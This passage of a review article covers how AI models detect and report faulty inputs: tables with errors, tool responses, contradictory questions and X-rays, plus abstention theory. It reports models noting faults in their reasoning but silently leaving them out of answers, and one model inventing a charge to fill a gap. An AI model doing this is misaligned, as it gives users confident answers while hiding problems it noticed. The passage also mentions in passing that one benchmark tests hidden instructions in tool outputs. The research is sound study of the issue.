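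The table below gives three models' accuracy on 313 of these items, all with tables of similar size. The models could run code.

| Fault | Example | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Missing data | An empty cell | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| Bad values | A placeholder such as 9999 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Outliers | A resting heart rate of 220 | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
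| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Inconsistent logic | An end time before the start time | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly from clean tables, but fewer than half when the columns contradicted each other. The prompt named all five kinds of fault and told the models to correct what they could and discard the rest, so these scores don't measure how well models detect faults unprompted. They would probably do worse.

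Running code helped models with the arithmetic more than with handling the faults. Gu and colleagues found that models often applied a standard clean-up, such as dropping every row with an empty cell, without working out what was wrong. o4-mini got 67.6% of items right when dropping the row was the right repair, but only 44.8% when it had to work out a value from the rest of the table, such as a missing body mass index from height and weight.

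RADAR marks an answer correct only if it matches the one that the repaired table gives. A model therefore gets full marks if it drops the bad rows without mentioning them, but none if it reports a negative fare and asks whether it was a refund, although many companies would prefer the question. Gu and colleagues chose faults with one correct repair so that they could mark answers objectively, which leaves out the cases where asking would help most.

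The scores also don't measure how often a model noticed a fault. A model can notice a fault and repair it badly, or remove it by habit without noticing. It could even answer without using the table, as Nie and colleagues found by withholding data files, though most of RADAR's answers would be hard to guess.

### Knowing where the fault is doesn't fix it

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 313 items to five newer models in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. With code, accuracy ranged from 32.6% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All five were less accurate than o4-mini, a small model from 2025, which averaged about 68% in the scores reported above. However, none of the five was among the leading models of late 2026, and small differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap.

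The researchers then tried to separate finding a fault from dealing with it. For 154 faulty tables, human reviewers identified the errors that affected the answer and decided how to repair them. Three models answered from the original table, from a copy with those errors marked, and from a repaired copy.

| Model, with code | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
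| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but these gains were statistically uncertain. Repairing the table raised accuracy to well over 90%, so the models could evidently do the calculation, and most of their mistakes came from handling the errors. Some answers counted as mistakes may have come from defensible repairs that differed from the reviewers', but the instructions specified when to correct a value and when to exclude the row, which leaves less room for disagreement.

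This is fairly good news if the aim is to report faults, because a model that finds a bad value could leave the repair to someone who knows the data. But the models weren't good at finding faults either. When the researchers asked Qwen Plus only to list the rows with errors that mattered, it found all of them in 45.5% of single readings. Combining five readings, each with the rows in a different order, raised this to 78.7%.

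The extra readings also produced more false alarms. The reviewers had found no error that affected the answer in 13 of the tables. Qwen Plus listed at least one row in 65% of single readings of these tables, and in 77% of cases after five readings. Thirteen tables are too few for a precise rate, but the rate is clearly too high for a check that would run on every table.

Row order also affected what the models found, although it doesn't change the correct answers or the result of a validation rule. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant errors 44% of the time when they were near the top of the table and 61% of the time when they were near the bottom.

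### Faults that cause no error message

Agents often get their data from tools, such as a search engine or a company database. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a system that tests what happens when a tool returns something wrong. The system runs an agent normally and records every tool response, then runs the agent again with one response altered, so that any difference can be traced to the fault.

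The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault. Some faults are obvious failures, such as a timeout or denied access. Others are data faults that cause no error message: an outdated value, two conflicting sources, an answer to a different question, or an empty result. The rest are attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's response.

| Agent | Tool failures (of 40) | Data faults (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) |
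|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple set-up | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step set-up | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

Every agent did worst on data faults. In one scenario, a user asks for India's most recent population figure, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented this figure as current. DeepSeek labelled it as old and added a 2024 estimate of 1.43 billion, and GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure.

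Standard fixes helped mainly with the obvious failures. When Mazumder and Lia made Llama's tools retry automatically, Llama went from passing 3 of the 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10. Combining all the fixes raised its score on empty results from 1 out of 10 to 7. But its score on out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every fix they tried. A retry doesn't help with out-of-date data because the tool has already returned a normal response.

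Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and describe the results as a hypothesis. Most of the models were old by 2026, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was recent. The scores cover only altered responses, so an agent that expressed doubt about every figure could do well on out-of-date data.

Agents that analyse data also tend to fail without an error message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result. Many of these failures came from the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong data, rather than from faults in the files. But each step of an analysis produces the input for the next, so an early mistake gives later steps faulty input.

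In one task, an agent had to place two top-five lists side by side. It joined them without specifying how to match the rows, so the join paired every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a tidy 25-row table. Yan and colleagues built a system that blocks such a join until the agent either specifies how to match the rows or confirms that it wants every combination.

The system also limits false alarms by checking whether it has enough evidence to reject an operation. Suppose an agent filters a column for "United States", but the system's list of the column's values includes only "USA" and "Canada". The system rejects the filter only if that list is complete, because otherwise "United States" could appear further down the column.

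With the same underlying model, this system produced 289 normal-looking wrong results, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, probably because a program can't easily determine which data a question requires.

### A table that grew 260-fold

Even a crude rule can catch a serious error that an agent would miss. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an agent that had to average an index of magnetic activity from three files of hourly measurements. The files had no column headings, so the code treated the first row of measurements as the headings. It then merged the files on the wrong columns. The code ran without an error, but the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have.

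A monitoring program caught the problem while the agent was still testing its code on 100 rows. The program contains no AI model and checks the output of each step against fixed limits.

| Change after a step | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | No limit set |
| Rise in the share of empty cells | 20 points | No limit set |

The merge broke two of these limits by multiplying the number of rows by 260 and raising the share of empty cells in the column used for matching by 45 percentage points. The system then replanned the step, supplied the right headings, and succeeded on the next attempt. The monitor could detect the error without any knowledge of magnetism or the question, because a merge that adds so many rows is almost always wrong.

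The limits are a compromise, because many correct steps also remove rows. Filtering a year of data down to January removes about 92% of the rows, which would count as critical. Khurana chose the limits by trial on 30 tasks, and other kinds of data may need different ones.

The same system missed a more ordinary fault, the placeholder numbers such as 9999.99 that scientific files often use to mean "no measurement". These placeholders corrupted the calculations in 18 of the 105 tasks in one run, and counting rows would not reveal the problem. Khurana eliminated these failures by adding code that removes the placeholders, but only after reviewing the failed runs.

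Detecting some faults takes background knowledge that simple rules lack. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, compared rules with a language model on two tasks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are correct (1 is perfect). In matching records of the same product, the rules scored 0.950 and the model 0.948. In finding listings with the wrong brand, the rules scored 0.721 and the model 0.833, because the model could draw on knowledge of which companies make which products. It would make sense to use rules for whatever they can express and a model for the rest.

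### Ordering stock at an out-of-date price

A fault can also be invisible in the table itself. A price that was correct four months ago looks the same as a current one, and only its date shows that it is old. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) tested what agents do with such prices when they have to place an order.

The task is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows how much customers will want. If unsold stock is worthless, the best order is just large enough to meet demand with this probability:

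(selling price − cost) ÷ selling price

Suppose an item sells for $10 and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. If each unit costs the shop $4, the best order is 60 units. If the cost has since risen to $7, the best order is 30. A shop that relies on the old cost and orders 60 can expect to make no profit, compared with $45 if it orders 30.

Besanson gave agents a faulty price and instructions for calculating the order, with no mention of data quality. Each case had a matching case with the correct price and the same customer demand, so the difference in cost was due to the fault. An order counted as wrong if the fault raised costs by at least 0.5%.

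In a pilot with only out-of-date prices, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 placed a wrong order 42% of the time. The main experiment added other price faults that might be visible in the metadata, such as a record that a newer version had replaced. Of the four Claude models tested, the cheapest, Haiku 4.5, placed a wrong order 60% of the time, and the most expensive, Fable 5, did so 62% of the time while costing about 15 times as much to run. None of the models flagged a problem with the data, and they did not express doubt more often when the price was wrong.

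The models seem to have used almost every price they received, so the 60% doesn't mean that they caught the other 40% of the faults. Those faults were too small to raise costs by 0.5%. A formula that calculates the best order for the displayed price predicted a rate of 43% in the pilot, almost exactly Sonnet 5's rate. The rate also depends on what counts as a wrong order. With the strictest definition that Besanson tried, the formula's rate in the main experiment would fall from about 62% to 33%.

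An earlier version of the agent, without the ordering instructions, lost nothing from out-of-date prices because it barely took the price into account. Its orders were poor even when the price was right. Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield". A test that measured only the harm from faulty data would have rated this agent the safest.

### What the gate caught

Besanson also built a gate that checks each record before the agent acts on it. Its rules test whether the record is recent, complete, in the expected format, of known origin and the only current version, and whether different sources agree. When a record fails, the gate can block the order, refer it to a person, or substitute a trusted value from a separate store without changing the original.

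The table compares the gate with a checker that receives the contents of the records but not their dates or origins. Each rate is based on 100 faulty cases.

| Fault | Checker without metadata | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Record replaced by a newer version | 100% | 100% |
| Two sources that disagree | 100% | 100% |
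| Duplicate supplier records with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Unlabelled change of units | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

Neither raised a false alarm. Besanson's discussion lists two faults that the gate missed, the change of units and the plausible wrong value, but the results show that the gate also missed the duplicate supplier records. Its rule for comparing sources didn't compare records filed under different keys.

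The gate caught five of the eight kinds of fault but recovered essentially none of the total loss. It had no rule for unit changes, which accounted for 83% of the loss that a perfect gate could have prevented. Without unit changes, it would have recovered 62%. So counting the kinds of fault that a set of rules catches can be a poor way to judge its value. For out-of-date prices alone, the average loss fell from $134 to about zero, but the $134 estimate was so uncertain that the true loss could already have been zero.

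### Would a model look up the date?

Besanson concludes that greater capability doesn't make a model more sceptical, and that the remedy is a gate with access to the metadata. The experiment supports the need for access better than it supports the claim about scepticism. The models never saw the dates, so they couldn't tell an old price from a new one. An experienced buyer given only the price would have made the same mistake. Besanson acknowledges this in a narrower statement of the result, that a better model can't recover metadata it doesn't have.

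The gate is therefore only one possible remedy. The software could also put the date next to the price, or give the agent a tool for looking up the date. To find out whether capability helps, researchers would need to run the same ordering task both ways and count how often each model used the date.

AgentCheck suggests that displaying the date would help only partly. The year was visible in the India scenario, but three of the five agents ignored it. The agents passed an average of 5 of the 10 scenarios with out-of-date data, and the best agent overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also passed 5. Four newer Claude models might do better, but AgentCheck didn't test them.

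There is less evidence on whether an agent would look up a date without being told to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyse a well-known minimum-wage dataset, and 94% inspected the data in the first tenth of their steps, partly because the prompt encouraged it. But an agent can inspect a table to learn its column names without checking whether the values are current.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) offers a more suitable test. It alters the results that data agents receive from their tools, such as by changing units or supplying outdated metadata, and distinguishes agents that check a result from those that also recover the right answer. The distinction matters because a check can itself return bad data. Besanson's gate has the same weakness. Its detection rate fell from 83% to 67% on the faults in that test when Besanson degraded the metadata, and it could not recognise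 an out-of-date price once the dates were erased.

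## Do models notice faults that they do not report?

AI models often notice faults that they don't report. In two 2026 tests where researchers could read the models' reasoning, the models left 27% and 46% of the faults they noted there out of their answers. But models also miss many faults altogether, and the user sees the same confident answer either way.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A question asks for a company's conversion cost, which is labor plus factory overheads. The text lists labor as $35,000, but a table in the accompanying image lists it as $25,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "There's a discrepancy here" in its reasoning. It later worked out that the two figures gave $82,000 and $72,000, both of them answer options, and chose $82,000 because the question stated the labor cost explicitly. Its answer showed the calculation but didn't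 mention the table's figure.

A model can fail such a test by not noticing that the figures differ, by noticing the difference but not reporting it, or by reporting the wrong problem.

### Twelve kinds of fault

MMPCBench tests 14 models on 3,146 faulty inputs, most of which combine a question with one or more images. AI models produced about 12,000 candidates by altering questions from existing tests in nine subjects, including medicine. Other models and then graduate students discarded any that lacked the intended fault or could still be answered. The prompts gave no hint that anything was wrong.

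The table shows how often the models reported each kind of fault.

| Fault | Inputs | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference to the image | 294 | 15.7% | 5.4% | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| Unclear request | 290 | 23.1% | 28.6% | 19.7% | 48.3% |
| Text contradicts image | 284 | 30.7% | 10.6% | 70.1% | 66.9% |
| Two images contradict each other | 288 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
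| Text contradicts itself | 290 | 39.0% | 17.9% | 49.5% | 83.1% |
| Light damage to key parts of the image | 150 | 18.9% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| Medium damage | 173 | 19.1% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 51.4% |
| Severe damage | 182 | 18.9% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 46.2% |
| Missing image | 300 | 46.0% | 47.0% | 28.7% | 71.0% |
| Missing question | 300 | 27.2% | 63.0% | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Image from an unrelated subject | 300 | 56.9% | 53.0% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
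| Answer that nobody could infer | 295 | 71.4% | 89.1% | 69.5% | 98.3% |

A fault counts as detected only if the answer explicitly points out a problem with the input, so silently correcting it counts as a miss. Each detected fault then gets two scores from 0 to 2. One is for diagnosis, meaning how accurately the answer identifies the fault. The other is for the remedy, which can be a stated correction, a request for clarification or a refusal. The overall score combines these measures:

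overall score = detection rate × (diagnosis ÷ 2 + remedy ÷ 2) ÷ 2

GPT-5.1, for example, detected 31.7% of the faults and averaged 1.79 for diagnosis and 1.95 for remedy. Its overall score is therefore 31.7 × (0.895 + 0.975) ÷ 2, or 29.6. Three AI models marked the answers. On a sample of 180 questions, they agreed with human markers 88% of the time on detection and about 75% of the time on diagnosis and remedy.

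The models' detection rate averaged 33.2%. They were no more likely to report severe damage (70% to 80% of an image's key regions) than light damage (20% to 30%). They reported fewer than half of the missing images, which roughly fits the high rate of mirages that Asadi and colleagues found.

The results for severe damage also show why diagnosis needs a separate score. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reported almost the same share of these faults, but GPT-5.1 averaged 1.91 for diagnosis and Gemini averaged 0.35. Gemini usually objected for the wrong reason, so a user wouldn't learn from its answer that the image needed replacing. In a small follow-up with two faults in each input, the best of five models flagged 76% of the inputs, but no model found both faults in more than 27%.

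Li and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is failing to raise the problem, because models that raised it usually explained it well. They cite a correlation of 0.97 between detection and the overall score, but this is weak evidence because detection is one of the factors in that score. The diagnosis scores also cover only the faults that models reported, which are probably the easiest to explain.

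### False alarms change the ranking

The main benchmark contains only faulty inputs, but an appendix also tests seven of the models on sound ones. It uses 639 original questions that two validators had judged sound as negative controls, along with a faulty version of each. The last column multiplies the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by the quality of the diagnosis and remedy.

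| Model | Faults reported | False alarms | Overall score, faulty inputs only | Score including false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 47.4 (1st) | 52.1 (1st) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 40.4 (2nd) | 47.6 (3rd) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 38.7 (3rd) | 44.2 (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 35.4 (4th) | 49.5 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 30.4 (5th) | 45.3 (4th) |
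| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 26.5 (6th) | 41.7 (6th) |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 22.9 (7th) | 37.2 (7th) |

Claude moves up from fourth to second, and the largest Qwen model keeps first place by a much smaller margin. But this ranking is still based on half of all inputs being faulty. If only one in 100 were faulty, the largest Qwen model would catch about 59 faults in 10,000 inputs and raise about 1,860 false alarms. Most users would probably prefer Claude, which would catch about 40 faults and raise about 150 false alarms.

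Most of the false alarms were mild. No model refused to answer more than one of the 639 sound questions. False alarm rates could be somewhat higher in ordinary use, because the validators had already removed the doubtful questions.

### What happens when models are told to check

Two earlier tests by the same group at Jilin University compared how well models detect errors unprompted and when told to check for them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced PCBench, which has 1,200 maths problems with contradictions or faulty working. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISEval, which has 2,100 faulty maths questions with images.

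| Test | Model | Unprompted | Told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBench | o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| | Average of 15 models | 25.6% | 66.3% |
| ISEval | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 55.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 57.7% |
| | Average of 10 models | 7.9% | 39.2% |

These gaps are large, but they don't measure how many faults the models noticed but did not report. The instruction could prompt a model to report a fault it had already noticed, or to look for one it would otherwise have missed. Neither test gave the same instruction with problems that had no fault, so some of the gain may come from models that object to almost everything, as Qwen3-VL-8B did in MedObvious.

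It is also sometimes reasonable for a model not to report a fault in ISEval. One of ISEval's seven categories includes questions with irrelevant information, which few people would complain about.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a PCBench problem shows a clearer failure. In the problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, yet the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards, which is half a skein. The model went over the contradiction repeatedly, dismissed the quarter as a distraction, and gave an answer based on 182 yards without telling the user about the contradiction.

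On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 956 tokens (short pieces of text) when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was faulty. An instruction to check the problem reduced the average for faulty problems to 1,014. Much of the extra text was probably an attempt to make sense of the contradiction, which the model could abandon once the instruction gave it a reason to report the fault. The reduction was much smaller for some other models, including o3-mini.

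### From the reasoning to the answer

In MMPCBench, the researchers could read the reasoning of five models, and they marked it separately from the answers.

| Model | Noted in reasoning | Reported in answer | Share of noted faults missing from answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
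| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |
| Average | 47% | 28% | 46% |

The five models noted faults at similar rates but differed widely in how many they reported. Claude reported more than twice as many as Doubao, mainly because it left out fewer of the faults it had noted.

Still, most of the unreported faults don't appear in the reasoning either. On average, the models failed to report 72% of the faults. They noted about three in ten of these (about 21% of all faults) in their reasoning but left them out of their answers. They apparently never noticed the rest, so if they had reported every fault they noted, they would still have missed about half of all the faults.

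Newer models seem to notice more faults. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations of films, books, products and the like. For the seven models with readable reasoning, the reasoning mentioned a fault in the request in about 79% of responses, and the answer mentioned one in about 58%. The models left 27% of the faults they had noted out of their answers, and GPT-5.5 left out 20%. The tasks differ too much from MMPCBench's for a direct comparison, but in *RPCBench* the faults that models noted and left out made up about half of all unreported faults.

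The 11 models tested reported 49% of the faults in faulty requests, but raised false alarms only 0.55% of the time on 400 matching sound requests. This suggests that a model can report many faults without objecting to everything, at least when the fault is in a written request.

When requests left something out, the models did not report 73% of the faults they had noted, but this may partly reflect good judgment. In one example, a customer asks which of two weight benches can support "my weight and the plates I'm using". One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds and the other has no listed limit. RPCBench treats the request as faulty because the customer gives no number. A model that recommended the 600-pound bench without mentioning this would fail, although many customers would be happy with that answer.

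More reasoning may help models report the faults they note. When Li and colleagues raised Claude's reasoning effort from low to high on 120 faulty inputs, the share of faults it reported rose from 39% to 47%, and the share of noted faults that it left out of its answer fell from 27% to 19%. In RPCBench, responses with the longest reasoning reported the fewest faults, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the model, the kind of fault and the length of the input.

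### What a probe can and cannot prove

A model could also register a fault without writing anything about it. Researchers look for this with linear probes. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

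If the probe succeeds, the internal state contains information that correlates with the label. This doesn't prove that the model uses that information, or that the probe detects the fault itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes for missing images have the same limits.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied probes to five open reasoning models working on maths problems, some of which were unsolvable. The models were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved, but on one set of unsolvable problems they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. One model invented a $9.99 handling charge to fill a gap in the question. Yet by the end of the models' reasoning, most of the probes distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy.

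That accuracy appears to include problems on which the models abstained, so it doesn't measure how often they answered even though their internal state indicated that information was missing. The probes also read the internal state while the model was writing its reasoning. If the model had just written that information was missing, a probe might detect little more than those words.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked them to explain why the problem was unsolvable. Many gave a correct explanation, but the request had already told them that there was a fault. A better test was to interrupt them and ask only for the answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had reasoned until it ran out of space, it correctly answered "I don't know" at some point when interrupted.

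Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models directly whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so the models did not have to volunteer the finding. A collapsed lung is a disease rather than an input fault, but the test can still show whether a model has information that its answer contradicts. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B said no to all 432 films that showed a collapsed lung, often describing its signs and then denying them. They did the same on 432 films from a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined the collapsed area.

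The researchers then trained probes on the second collection. The table shows how often each probe ranked a random film with a collapsed lung above a random film without one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Collapsed lungs reported | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 72% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 75% |
| Lingshu-7B | 86% | 85% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47% | 89% |

The two failing models therefore seem to contain some information about the collapsed lung, but less than the others do. This is uncertain, because many patients in the first collection already had a chest drain, which a probe could detect instead. When the researchers left out the films with drains, the probes for the failing models did no better than guessing, although only 92 films with a collapsed lung remained. In another check, removing the drain signal from the internal states made little difference.

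Kale and Bajwa consider the second collection decisive because radiologists had confirmed each collapsed lung. But a patient with a collapsed lung can also have a drain, so confirming the collapse doesn't rule out a drain. They also describe the finding as "suppressed at the output", though they acknowledge that the probe doesn't show whether the model uses it. A weak signal could explain the result without any suppression.

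Comparing how strongly a model favors "yes" over "no" helps distinguish these possibilities. On the first collection, Qwen's preference ranked films correctly only 59% of the time, so changing the threshold for saying "yes" would not make its answers useful. By contrast, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that said "yes" to every item in a validity test, although its preference ranked the items correctly 89% of the time. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, so the information was still present in the model just before it answered.

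A probe that detects errors well may still reveal little about what a model will do. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes separated faulty from sound working almost perfectly, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that such a signal is "diagnostic, not causal". To show that a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

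### Why a noticed fault might go unreported

The usual explanation is that training rewards models for completing the task. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* suggests that models learn mostly from sound problems and that people prefer a finished answer to a complaint about the question. MMPCBench's results fit this explanation. Models from the same family had overall scores within 10 points of one another, while scores for different families could differ by more than 30 points, so a developer's methods seem to matter more than a model's size. But models in a family also share data and image-processing components, and neither benchmark varied the training to test the explanation.

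*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) gives a similar account of questions that assume something false. Its researchers read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim, and found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. They think training models to reach a single correct answer pushes the models towards a confident conclusion.

A related explanation is that models follow the norm of answering the question asked. A student who finds two conflicting figures in an exam will usually pick one, because a blank answer gets no marks. Many of these benchmarks adapt exam questions, and Claude's reasoning about the conversion cost looks a lot like exam technique. This would explain why an instruction to check helps so much, but not why Liu and colleagues' models rarely used the "I don't know" option in the prompt, or why two models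 said there was no collapsed lung when asked directly.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produces an answer. A model may raise a doubt and then dismiss it. If it raises similar doubts about sound inputs, dismissing them is often right. MMPCBench reports false alarms for answers but not for reasoning, so it can't show whether models raise such doubts about sound inputs.

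A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Claude noted 51% of MMPCBench's faults in its reasoning and reported 72% of those, which accounts for reports on about 37% of the inputs. It reported faults on 40%, so its reasoning did not mention the fault behind a few of its reports, unless the markers missed it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It found that models could still reach the right answer after their reasoning was corrupted, even when the corrupted text was all they had to work from.

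Training and the exam norm seem the most likely explanations for Claude's response to the accounting question, because Claude identified the conflict and gave its reason for choosing a figure. A weak signal may be enough to explain the collapsed lung case. If a model's reasoning is readable, a separate program could pass the model's doubts on to the user. For the five models in MMPCBench, this could raise the share of faults reported from 28% to about 49%, but the number of extra false alarms is unknown.

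## When should a system stop and report instead of answering?

A system should stop and report when the expected harm from answering is greater than the expected harm from stopping. The estimate for answering has to include the chance that the input is invalid, which a model's confidence in its answer usually leaves out. The system shouldn't report every doubt, because faults are rare enough that most reports would be false alarms, and people learn to ignore those.

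The relevant theory is selective prediction, the study of predictors that may decline to answer. Its basic result is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as declining to answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. This rule is optimal if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each answer. For example, a model that too readily labels chest X-rays normal could have a higher threshold for "normal" than for "pneumonia".

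The costs can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where nobody can easily say how bad an unnecessary handover is compared with a crash. Developers can instead fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities involved:

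coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

A model that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 2%. Lower risk usually means lower coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for some data, a simple linear classifier that must never make a mistake has to decline every case.

The trade-off is often much better in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv rank about 5,000 labelled images by a neural network's confidence, then search for a confidence threshold above which the error rate stays below a target, allowing for chance. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything.

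| Target error rate | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

The method guarantees each target with 99.9% probability, but only if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. If the labelled set contains no flipped or misfiled films, the guarantee doesn't cover them. One misfiled film in a thousand would barely change the average error rate, but a software update that mirrored every film from one machine could raise it far above the target without lowering the model's confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for language models that also depends on how well the labelled examples represent later questions.

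### Sure of the answer, unsure of the film

Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a patient having pneumonia, provided the X-ray is the patient's own. A separate program compares the X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and estimates a 10% chance that it belongs to someone else. Assume the answer is certainly wrong if the X-ray is someone else's, and that stopping carries a penalty of 0.05.

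By Chow's rule, the model should answer, because the 0.01 chance of error is below 0.05. But that 0.01 applies only to valid films. The full expected cost of answering is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

The expected loss from answering is more than twice the expected loss from stopping, so the system should stop. It should stop whenever the chance of an invalid film exceeds about 4%. Making the model more accurate would hardly matter, because the expected loss from answering would still be 0.1 even if the model never misread a valid film.

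Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a general version of this rule. The system should answer if the following score is no higher than the cost of declining a valid input:

score = risk of error if valid + (cost of answering an invalid input − cost of declining it) × odds that the input is invalid

In the example, the score is 0.01 + (1 − 0.05) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.116. It differs from 0.109 because the formula rearranges the comparison, but the decision is the same. If invalid inputs never occur, the last term is zero, which leaves Chow's rule.

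The odds that an input is invalid depend on how common invalid inputs are and on how much more likely this particular input is among invalid inputs than among valid ones. A misfiled film shows an ordinary chest, so the picture provides almost no evidence and the odds stay near the base rate. If 75 films in 100,000 are misfiled, the score rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0107. Even a perfect analysis of the picture would not justify stopping, so the evidence has to come from outside the image.

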